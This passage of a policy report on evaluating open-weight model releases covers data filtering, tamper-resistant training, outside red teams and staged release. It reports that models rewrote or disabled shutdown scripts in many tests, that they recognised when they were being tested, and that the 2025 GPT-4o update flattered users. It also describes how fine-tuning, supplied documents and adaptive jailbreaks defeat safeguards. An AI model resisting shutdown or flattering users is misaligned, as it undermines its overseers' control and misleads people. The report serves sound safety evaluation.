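However, the computing for the attack was very cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or $68 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get, since the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might need rarer expertise. These obstacles would stop most novices, but not the well-funded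 attacker in OpenAI's study.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to larger models. The researchers stopped training once their models scored just over 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, not far above the 46% scored by always choosing the longest answer. Even the unfiltered model therefore had fairly modest knowledge of the subject. Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models tested. A model that size might work out some of what the filter removed, or learn it faster during an attack.

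Still, this is the best evidence that a safeguard in open weights can survive more than a token attempt to remove it.

### Why halving the biology data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, as mentioned earlier, but this had little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests and whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They first trained both models in the same way not to refuse, so that refusals would not distort the scores. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

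The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't as clean as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. But the result is what one would expect from removing documents at random. If a fact appears in five documents and each has an even chance of being removed, the probability that at least one remains is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. For a fact in only two documents, the probability is still 75%. O'Brien and colleagues removed a smaller share of their data than OpenAI removed from those biology datasets, but they tried to remove every document on the subject.

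Wallace and colleagues reach the encouraging conclusion that an attacker may not gain much quickly by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology. This is reasonable for the kind of biology data that OpenAI cut by half, but less convincing for the hazardous documents it filtered out, because the comparison with o4-mini does not test the effect of putting those documents back.

An evaluator learns little from the amount of training data a developer has removed. The developer needs to show that the removal reduced the model's knowledge, preferably by comparing the model with a version trained on the full data.

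### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is more convenient than filtering because a developer can apply it to a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues tested a leading method, circuit breaking, which adds a small set of weights and trains them on harmless and dangerous examples. The training aims to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless examples. On dangerous ones, it aims to move that activity in a direction unrelated to the original, which scrambles the information the model would need to answer.

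They also tested a version that adds latent adversarial training. During training, a program alters the model's internal activity to try to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to resist. This is meant to help it resist later attacks as well.

Before any fine-tuning, both versions of circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning undid them much sooner than it undid filtering. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A hospital that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its paperwork could remove the protection without noticing.

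Other methods have not done much better. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistant methods within several hundred training steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. They chose not to test TAR, a related method, because it is expensive and delicate. In earlier studies, TAR had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

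This is likely because these methods start with a model that already has the knowledge. In a 2023 study, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can restore the abilities it hides. An attacker with a filtered model has to teach it the subject, which takes more data.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on biology documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. This seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. A developer that plans to mislead attackers this way should check that it isn't helping them.

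### When the attacker supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but the model can still use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Anyone who can give a filtered model the right paper, or connect it to a search engine, can therefore get around part of the protection.

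Circuit breaking was more useful here. Models that combined it with filtering resisted answering even when the answer was in the text. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstract, all of the defences failed. A developer that tests each attack separately would miss this failure and might think the two safeguards covered each other's weaknesses.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can supply the dangerous information, people can find it without a model, so the model may add little. That is probably right when the attacker needs a single fact from a single abstract, which is what their questions tested. The argument is weaker when the attacker has collected twenty papers and cannot tell which one explains why an experiment failed. A capable model might help with that even if it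 had never seen the papers.

A hosted provider can make use of this weakness by training a model without the dangerous knowledge and giving only trusted researchers a database that contains it. With open weights, the developer cannot control which documents people give the model.

### The useful knowledge that filtering removes

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering had no visible effect on general knowledge, common sense or reading. But the researchers left questions on virology and medical genetics out of their test of useful biology because these overlapped too much with the dangerous subjects. We therefore learn little from the study about how much less useful a filtered model would be to a virologist or a doctor.

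Their filters were deliberately broad, and a better classifier might keep more of the harmless documents. Some losses are unavoidable because the same facts about how a virus spreads can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Open weights make these losses easier to repair, since a hospital can fine-tune the model on medical literature. If that works well, an attacker could probably do something similar.

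### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, and less well on general tendencies. In other studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on everything. Filtering would probably do little to stop the model that writes fraudulent letters, for example, because persuasive writing appears throughout the training data.

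Hacking involves some specialised knowledge, such as details of known flaws, but it also depends heavily on ordinary programming skills. A hacker has to read unfamiliar code, notice what the programmer overlooked, run tools and keep track of the results. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

China's Alibaba faced this overlap when it trained Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that Alibaba removed training material on offensive cyberattacks but kept material on finding and repairing flaws. It also added security checks to the model's programming exercises to prevent weaknesses such as code injection and faulty access controls. Learning to avoid these weaknesses in its own code presumably makes a model better at spotting them in other people's code.

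Lost hacking skills may also be cheaper to restore, because success is much easier to check in hacking exercises than in biology. An attacker can let the model practise without paying experts to write or grade answers. This kind of practice barely improved gpt-oss, but OpenAI was trying to add to the model's existing skills, and restoring recently suppressed skills might be easier.

### Three claims of success in 2026

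#### Moonshot

Moonshot published the most informative figures on reduced hacking ability in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had removed cyber-related material from mid-training, a phase that adds more specialised data after most of pretraining, and from reinforcement learning. It kept general coding in both stages.

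K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without its safeguards scored 90.5%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody outside the company had verified the results.

The comparison isolates the effect of the filtering much better than a comparison with a competitor's model would. The filtered model failed 19% of the test, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%, but an attacker can try again. If K3.1 Pro had an 81% chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. With the illustrative α of 0.5 from the previous section, two attempts would succeed about 90% of the time, roughly matching one attempt by the unfiltered version. Retrying would not help if the model always failed the same tasks, so Moonshot should also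 report results for repeated attempts.

K3.1 Pro also did better on this test than its predecessor, K3, despite the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training after pretraining, and reports that its score on an internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The simplest explanation is that better general coding ability improved the model's hacking more than the filtering reduced it. The filter may also have missed some material.

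*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that K3.1 Pro is built on the same base model as K3. Whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining therefore predates Moonshot's filtering of the later stages of training, and an attacker might only need to revive it. The drop from 90.5% to 81.0% does not show how much retraining that would take.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, a successor to K3 could be much better at hacking than K3 and still meet this aim. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, published tests of K3 by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models.

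#### Tencent

The Chinese company Tencent released Hy4, an open-weight model, on 4 November. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company said it had filtered out training content on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, leaving mainly defensive material. The article gives no scores with and without the filtering, so readers can't tell how it affected Hy4's abilities.

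If the filtering worked, it may also have made Hy4 less useful to defenders. Security staff do penetration testing, in which they attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Hugging Face needed open-weight models for reverse engineering after its break-in.

#### Alibaba

Alibaba's safety claim for Qwen4-Max is even less informative about open weights, because the company did not publish the model's weights. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) notes that this is a change from earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba's evidence is a review by its own experts, who concluded that the model had become substantially better at cyber defence and significantly safer against offensive use, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad*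 reports that nobody has independently verified the company's safety results.

Outsiders cannot fine-tune their own copy of Qwen4-Max, so they cannot test how well the reduction in its hacking ability would survive retraining. Whether it survives will matter in practice if Alibaba publishes smaller Qwen4 models, which it plans to do, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. Alibaba would need to test those models separately, because a smaller model might lose a different amount of hacking ability and would be cheaper to retrain.

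#### What the evidence supports so far

These companies also have a commercial reason to advertise reductions. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The companies' claims may still be true, but this incentive makes outside verification more valuable. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material offers good protection for its cost but cannot eliminate the risk. That seems fair, though without tests of retraining, nobody knows how good the protection is.

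### Which safeguards an evaluator may count

The table applies to deliberate misuse of downloaded weights. An evaluator assessing accidents can give more credit to refusals and any filter published with the model, because most users have no reason to remove them.

| Safeguard | Credit against deliberate misuse | Evidence the developer should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and bans on a server | None | No test result can help, because downloaded copies run without them |
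| Refusal training | None against anyone who can fine-tune the model or download an altered copy | Scores after removing the refusals |
| Tamper-resistant training | A short delay at most, on present evidence | Long fine-tuning attacks by several methods, including training on harmless text and attacks that also supply documents |
| Filtering out specialised biology | Some, up to the strongest attack tested | A comparison with an unfiltered version, then fine-tuning with expert data, with and without documents and search |
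| Thinning out biology data | None for the reduction alone | The same evidence as for full filtering |
| Filtering out hacking material | Little until someone has tested its durability | Scores with and without filtering over repeated attempts, then retraining with hacking practice and good tools |

The strongest attack tested should be at least as strong as what the developer assumed an attacker could do when it set the release bar. An attack that costs $68 in computing may fairly test protection against a hobbyist, but a developer worried about someone with $1 million needs a stronger test unless there is good evidence that more computing would not help.

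An evaluator should also avoid counting a safeguard twice. If the developer has fine-tuned its filtered model as an attacker would, the resulting score already reflects any protection the filter gave. Lowering the score further to account for the filter would make the model look safer than it is.

A developer also needs stronger proof that a safeguard will last when the release decision relies more on it. Suppose a developer will withhold any model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous capability. If its model would score 35 even without filtering, a weak filter matters little to the case for release. If the model would score 60 without filtering and scores 40 with it, the case depends entirely on the filter, and an attacker needs to recover only 10 points to reach 50. The developer should then keep the weights private until it has shown that the attacker it is worried about could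 not recover that much.

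## Using outside red teams and reviewers

The people who built a safeguard often miss the easiest way around it, because they tend to attack it in the ways they had in mind when they designed it. They may also be eager to see the model released. A developer can ask outsiders to attack the model, run their own benchmarks on it, or review the developer's testing methods. The times in the table are rough guesses.

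| Job | Access needed | Time needed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the model | The release candidate without service-layer safeguards; for a worst-case estimate, also the ability to fine-tune it | Weeks, with enough left for another repair round | What kinds of attack worked and how often, without the working prompts |
| Run their own benchmarks | The same, with enough queries for repeated attempts and a promise that the developer won't keep the questions | Days for an existing benchmark, months for a new one | All the scores, under terms agreed before anyone has seen them |
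| Review the method | Draft plans, descriptions of the training data, transcripts and the release bar | A few weeks, before the main tests begin | The recommendations and what the developer did about each |

A developer may hesitate to give outsiders the weights before release because a leak would make them public. Hosted fine-tuning is a reasonable compromise. Thinking Machines' Tinker service, for example, lets customers train a model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. An outside tester could use a service like this for malicious fine-tuning without having a copy of the weights.

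A developer has a good reason to leave working attack instructions out of a published report, but that reason doesn't justify leaving out a bad test score.

For gpt-oss, SecureBio ran its own biology tests and joined METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang in reviewing OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning method. OpenAI showed the reviewers an early draft of its paper and gave them one hour to question the researchers.

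### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

METR reviewed only OpenAI's method. It did not assess gpt-oss-120b as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either bring out more of the model's dangerous capability or add a test. It also had to be feasible within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain.

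The time limit made the advice practical, since the tests on gpt-oss-120b were still to come. But it also restricted how serious a flaw the reviewers could ask OpenAI to fix. A reviewer who thought the biology tests needed a three-month trial with real novices could not have recommended one within the guidelines.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table gives its own count of what OpenAI did with them.

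| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented | Urgent recommendations | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

According to METR, OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight, probably because it considers the sixth urgent recommendation only partly addressed. OpenAI followed most of the advice on elicitation but adopted only a third of the proposed tests, presumably because new tests take longer to build.

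OpenAI reported that it received 22 recommendations from all the reviewers combined and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. These totals don't quite fit METR's. If METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, then the other reviewers made only five, but six more urgent ones are needed to reach OpenAI's total of 12. OpenAI and METR must have counted or classified something differently.

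### What the reviewers changed

The most valuable result of the outside advice was probably TroubleshootingBench. METR had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI responded partly by adding this similar test, which the models could not have seen in training. Because gpt-oss-120b clearly beat competing open-weight models on it, the test provided some of the best evidence against OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little.

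The reviewers also made the simulated attacker stronger. METR suggested the extra training data resembling ProtocolQA, and OpenAI used o3 to insert the errors in it. OpenAI also checked its training settings with colleagues to get the best performance it could.

Other changes made the results easier to interpret. OpenAI separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability, explained who its human experts were, and moved to the latest version of SecureBio's virology test. METR also recommended graphs of how success rises with repeated attempts, for both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in its model card that it had added both, but METR found them for only one evaluation in the published paper. METR still counted that recommendation as implemented, so its total of eight may be too high.

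OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations and explained why. These recommendations probably came from reviewers other than METR, since METR considers all six of its own at least partly addressed.

One suggestion was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had already done this on some tests and expected little gain from extending it to the rest. That seems fair for cybersecurity, where it had raised scores by only a few points.

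Reviewers also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied, correctly, that this would leave a major gap. But keeping the test was also convenient for OpenAI, because without it, its comparison model, o3, would have beaten the experts on all the remaining original biology evaluations.

The third recommendation was that OpenAI estimate how much gpt-oss would help an attacker who turns to it only when a capable hosted model refuses a question. OpenAI answered that this comparison would reveal little because hosted models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. This is a good reason not to run the comparison on those questions, but it also means that OpenAI's tests could not measure one of the more plausible ways an open-weight model adds risk.

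### The thresholds OpenAI did not share

OpenAI addressed one of METR's recommendations only in part. METR had asked it to state clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert scores the model would have to beat, but had not asked to set those criteria or judge whether they were correct. OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA, but otherwise referred to its wider decision process, which it called "holistic".

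METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had recorded them before seeing the results. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

A developer can record a threshold and still use judgement, as long as it explains any departure from the threshold. Judgement is useful because a developer that followed a fixed score mechanically might release a dangerous model that happened to score low on one test. OpenAI could also have shown METR its thresholds without making them public, since METR had already signed a nondisclosure agreement. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently check whether the thresholds changed when the results came in.

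METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. Because new benchmarks make this difficult, it suggests as a compromise that developers update the thresholds regularly and share each version with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that relies on it. Reviewers of an open-weight release should, it seems, ask for at least this.

The nondisclosure agreement also required METR to submit its text to OpenAI for approval. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it made one material edit. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria.

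The deletion concerned the main point on which METR and OpenAI still disagreed, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's account of its criteria changed between the two versions. METR deserves credit for disclosing both the edit and the agreement. Still, giving a developer the right to approve a report is a poor condition for an independent review, because the developer could block a much harsher report, and the public might never know it existed.

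### Inkling's four outside testers

Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling, each with its own area to test.

| Tester | Remit |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse: getting the model to break the company's written rules for its behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Vulnerable users: suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cybersecurity |
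| Apollo Research | Loss of control: scheming, sabotage and whether the model notices that it is in a test |

Dividing the work makes sense because these jobs call for different skills. Someone who can judge a plan for growing a pathogen may not know how a conversation with a person who has anorexia can go wrong.

According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where safeguards were the issue, they found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. The company also states in its model card that Inkling was materially below the frontier in the capabilities relevant to loss of control. The company's summaries contain no scores from individual testers. They also don't specify how long each tester had or whether it was free to publish, so it is hard to judge how independent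 the testing was.

The model card discloses that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests when the user presents them as role-play or asks indirectly. Thinking Machines considers this weakness typical of open-weight models and advises companies to screen requests and answers with a filter such as Meta's Llama Guard.

The comparison with other models is less persuasive for self-harm than for biological weapons. A determined attacker refused by one model will look for another. A teenager who drifts into a role-play about self-harm in a companion app probably doesn't know which model the app uses and is unlikely to look for a worse one, so a good response from the model may prevent the harm.

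### Why ordinary harms need their own testers

Thinking Machines also tested Inkling for flattery, manipulation, encouraging emotional dependence, and agreeing with delusions, because tests of virology and hacking do not measure how a model treats a lonely person. Some of these problems emerge only gradually. A model might respond sensibly when a user first mentions being followed, but forty messages later help draw up a list of suspects. The outside testing therefore included long, open-ended conversations to catch problems that single-question benchmarks would miss.

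Inkling accepts images and speech as well as text. A model that recognises a written suicide threat in English may miss the same threat spoken in Portuguese, or one implied by a photograph of a bottle of pills. Thinking Machines ran its in-house tests in 17 languages across text, images and audio, but does not say how many of these combinations the outside testers covered.

Handshake AI's remit had four subjects, which in 17 languages and three media make 204 combinations. Testing each combination by hand with ten half-hour conversations would take 1,020 hours, or about five weeks for a team of five working full time. A developer could barely fit this into the repair rounds in the earlier calendar, if it had found testers who spoke the languages. More realistically, it would use software for a first pass and save the human testers for the subjects, languages and media in which the model did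 worst.

These testers should also report when a model is too cautious. On FORTRESS, the safety test mentioned earlier, Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the adversarial prompts, at 96.0%, but it scored only 55.1% on the harmless ones, where Inkling scored 95.9%. A model that refuses to discuss eating disorders would do well in a search for harmful answers, but it would be no help to someone trying to recover from one.

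Inkling's model card recommends that companies building on the model evaluate it themselves for their own use, language and population, particularly if they serve vulnerable groups. This is good advice, but many small companies will not have the money to follow it.

### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026, according to Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared 104 days later.

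Concordia AI's terms with DeepSeek were better than METR's in one important respect. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. They agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome. This removes the most obvious reason to be lenient, though a consultancy may still hope for another contract.

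Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It ran tests with and without guardrails, which are extra safeguards around the model.

| Area | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model helps users find and exploit flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | It beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
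| Chemistry | It knows a good deal but is behind the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Its attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but still clearly less than other models |
| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

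Overall, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to its responses. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who download the weights get that protection only if they add guardrails themselves.

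The shutdown figures need caution because Concordia AI found that the model often seemed to know it was being tested, especially in the test of resistance to shutdown. A model that notices a test may behave differently elsewhere, and these results don't show whether it would behave better or worse. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University found the same ability to recognize tests in several leading Chinese and Western models, including at least one from Meta. Outside testers therefore need the full transcripts as well as the scores. Concordia checked its logs for signs of test awareness and for cases in which the model looked up answers or exploited the test environment.

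Concordia tested the model as a black box, seeing only its inputs and outputs through an API. Testers often face this restriction before release, but by November anyone could download this model. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Li Xiaojian, Fangcun AI's chief executive, points out that open weights give outsiders more opportunity for scrutiny than closed systems do. Concordia could have used that opportunity to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Its assessment shows how the released model behaves under pressure, but not what someone could make it do by modifying the weights.

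### What a late finding can still do

Findings after release can help people use a model more safely. Fangcun AI tested a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. A company running the model can quickly add the same instruction. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so the improvement in real use may be larger or smaller.

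Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek and worked through the public API, so it did not need anyone's permission to test or publish. But relying on the public API also meant that its results on the new model came after people had begun using it. Fangcun ran its 34 evaluations between 4 and 25 October, and DeepSeek released the model on 17 October, so any evaluations before then were presumably of older versions.

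Findings that arrive after a release can also improve the next model. Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one, though DeepSeek has not said which outside criticism, if any, prompted the changes. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. DeepSeek cannot recall the weights of either version.

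Concordia's terms did not require DeepSeek to wait. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* describes outside checks as increasingly common among Chinese developers. Stan reports that Tencent had Fangcun AI and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, test Hy4 before its release. DeepSeek's new policy may push it to do the same. 程 reports that the documents published with each model must now summarise its evaluation results, including those from outside. If DeepSeek wants to include an outside assessment in those documents, it will have to commission one early enough to read the results while it can still withhold the weights.

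## Releasing in stages and learning from use

An outside assessor can test a model for months and still miss a fault that ordinary users find on the first day. Many developers of hosted models therefore rely on iterative deployment, correcting faults as they appear in use. If developers learn more from use than from further testing, an open-weight developer that spends extra months testing in private may give up a lot for little additional safety.

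### The case for learning from use

Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 conversations. Ten testers who each hold 50 conversations a day for 20 days will hold 10,000 in total, so they have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. A service with a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily.

The public also tries things that testers don't think of. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it had worried a good deal about people using its language models for disinformation, but that the abuse it found included spam promoting dubious medical products. People may also use a model in languages that its developer didn't test. Thinking Machines ran its in-house tests of Inkling in 17 languages, while the French company Mistral's open-weight model Mistral Large 4 is supposed to handle more than 160, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

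Frequent releases also keep each step small. If a developer releases two years of improvements together, schools, banks and hospitals have to adjust to all of them at once.

Finally, people who defend computer systems need capable models. Defending software often begins with proving that a flaw is real, which looks much like an attack. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's claim that its Large 4 model, nicknamed Le Chonk, solved 93% of the Cybench hacking exercises, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Those two models could probably solve many of the exercises, but defenders can't use them for tasks they refuse.

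### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and people soon posted examples. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI later explained how it had missed the fault. Its standard tests looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the launch.

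This is a good example of iterative deployment working. Users found in a weekend a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the update for everyone. But the fault could have been foreseen. Researchers had been studying flattery in language models for years, and OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong. OpenAI might have caught it before launch with a better test or by giving more weight to the testers' impressions.

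The episode also shows that a developer can make a model worse by treating its users' approval as evidence of safety. The users in the trial seemed to like the new version, presumably in part because people like flattery. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and thought this had probably contributed to the problem.

Withdrawing a hosted model limits the harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice during those few days.

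### When to stop testing

If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its flattery would have remained in every copy that nobody replaced. A developer that can't withdraw a model has more reason to find faults before release, so it should test for longer, but it can't test forever.

Suppose a developer has finished its planned tests and is considering extra weeks of testing. The first extra week has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, and the chance halves every week after that. Each week of delay does 1.5 units of harm, including lost sales and what the public loses by waiting. Finding a fault before release averts 20 units of harm if the model is hosted, because the provider would otherwise notice the fault in use and withdraw the model fairly soon. It averts 200 units if the weights are open.

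The expected gain from another week is the chance of finding a fault multiplied by the harm averted. The developer should continue while that gain exceeds 1.5.

| Extra week | Chance of finding a serious fault | Expected gain if hosted | Expected gain if open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.0 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.0 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
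| 5 | 0.625% | 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The hosted developer should stop testing after one week and the open-weight developer after four. Both follow the same rule, so a company that tests its hosted models briefly isn't necessarily careless, but it would be careless to use that schedule for an open release.

The ratio between the two answers depends on the assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time.

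| Assumption changed | Extra weeks if hosted | Extra weeks if open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| A week of delay costs 3 units | 0 | 3 |
| The first week has a 5% chance of finding a fault | 0 | 3 |
| The chance falls by 20% a week instead of 50% | 2 | 12 |
| A find averts ten times as much harm | 4 | 8 |
| A find averts a fifth as much harm | 0 | 2 |

Making the harm ten times worse adds only three or four weeks, because the chance of finding anything keeps halving. Slowing that decline makes a bigger difference to the open release, which then needs 12 weeks. (It also implies a worse model. With unlimited time, the testers would find a serious fault half the time, compared with a fifth of the time in the original example.)

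The harm averted is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody knows reliably how much damage criminals would do with one additional capable model, and for an open-weight model the answer depends on what attackers could already download. If rivals' models make most of the same harm possible, a find might avert 40 units instead of 200, and two extra weeks would be enough. This is the marginal-risk argument again, with the same danger that each developer excuses itself by pointing to the others.

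A developer can use a record of when its testers found each fault to estimate how fast the chance of finding another is falling. But testers may find fewer faults because they have run out of ideas, even if the model still has many. OpenAI might never have caught GPT-4o's flattery by running the same tests for more weeks. A new team or a new kind of test can raise the chance of finding faults again, so the developer should try one before concluding that further testing is no longer useful.

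Losses are easier to estimate, but they fall on different people. The developer loses sales during a delay, while the harm falls mostly on strangers. If an open-weight developer counted only a tenth of the 200 units of harm, it would stop testing after one week under the rule, as it would for a hosted model.

The rule also counts only the coming week's losses and gains, so it can wrongly reject a slow test. Suppose a malicious fine-tuning test takes three weeks, has a 10% chance of revealing a serious fault, and gives no result until the end. The first week alone loses 1.5 units and gains nothing, so the rule rejects the test. Over all three weeks, the test loses 4.5 units but has an expected gain of 20 for an open model, so the developer should run it. For a hosted model the expected gain is only 2, and the company could reasonably spend its time on something else.

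Hosting the model during the tests may also change how long the developer should wait before publishing the weights. If a monitored preview reduces the loss from waiting from 1.5 units a week to 0.3, because most customers can already use the model, then seven extra weeks are justified under the original assumptions. This is the main attraction of staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps.

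### GPT-2

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. In February OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the largest because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August and the full model in November.

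During those nine months, OpenAI worked with university researchers, looked for signs of misuse and built a program that recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse before the final release.

That result is weak evidence about whether the caution was necessary, because GPT-2 was not very capable. The delay also gave OpenAI less control than it seemed to. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing.

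Releasing a model's smaller versions first gives people weights they can alter, which a hosted preview does not. With GPT-2, this let OpenAI and outside researchers study real modifications before the largest version was public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts to see what propaganda it would produce.

Releasing a smaller model first works as a precaution only if that model is less dangerous. That was a reasonable assumption for GPT-2, but Inkling-Small does slightly better than Inkling at some programming tasks and needs less hardware, so releasing it first would not obviously have been cautious.

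### The stages Thinking Machines proposes

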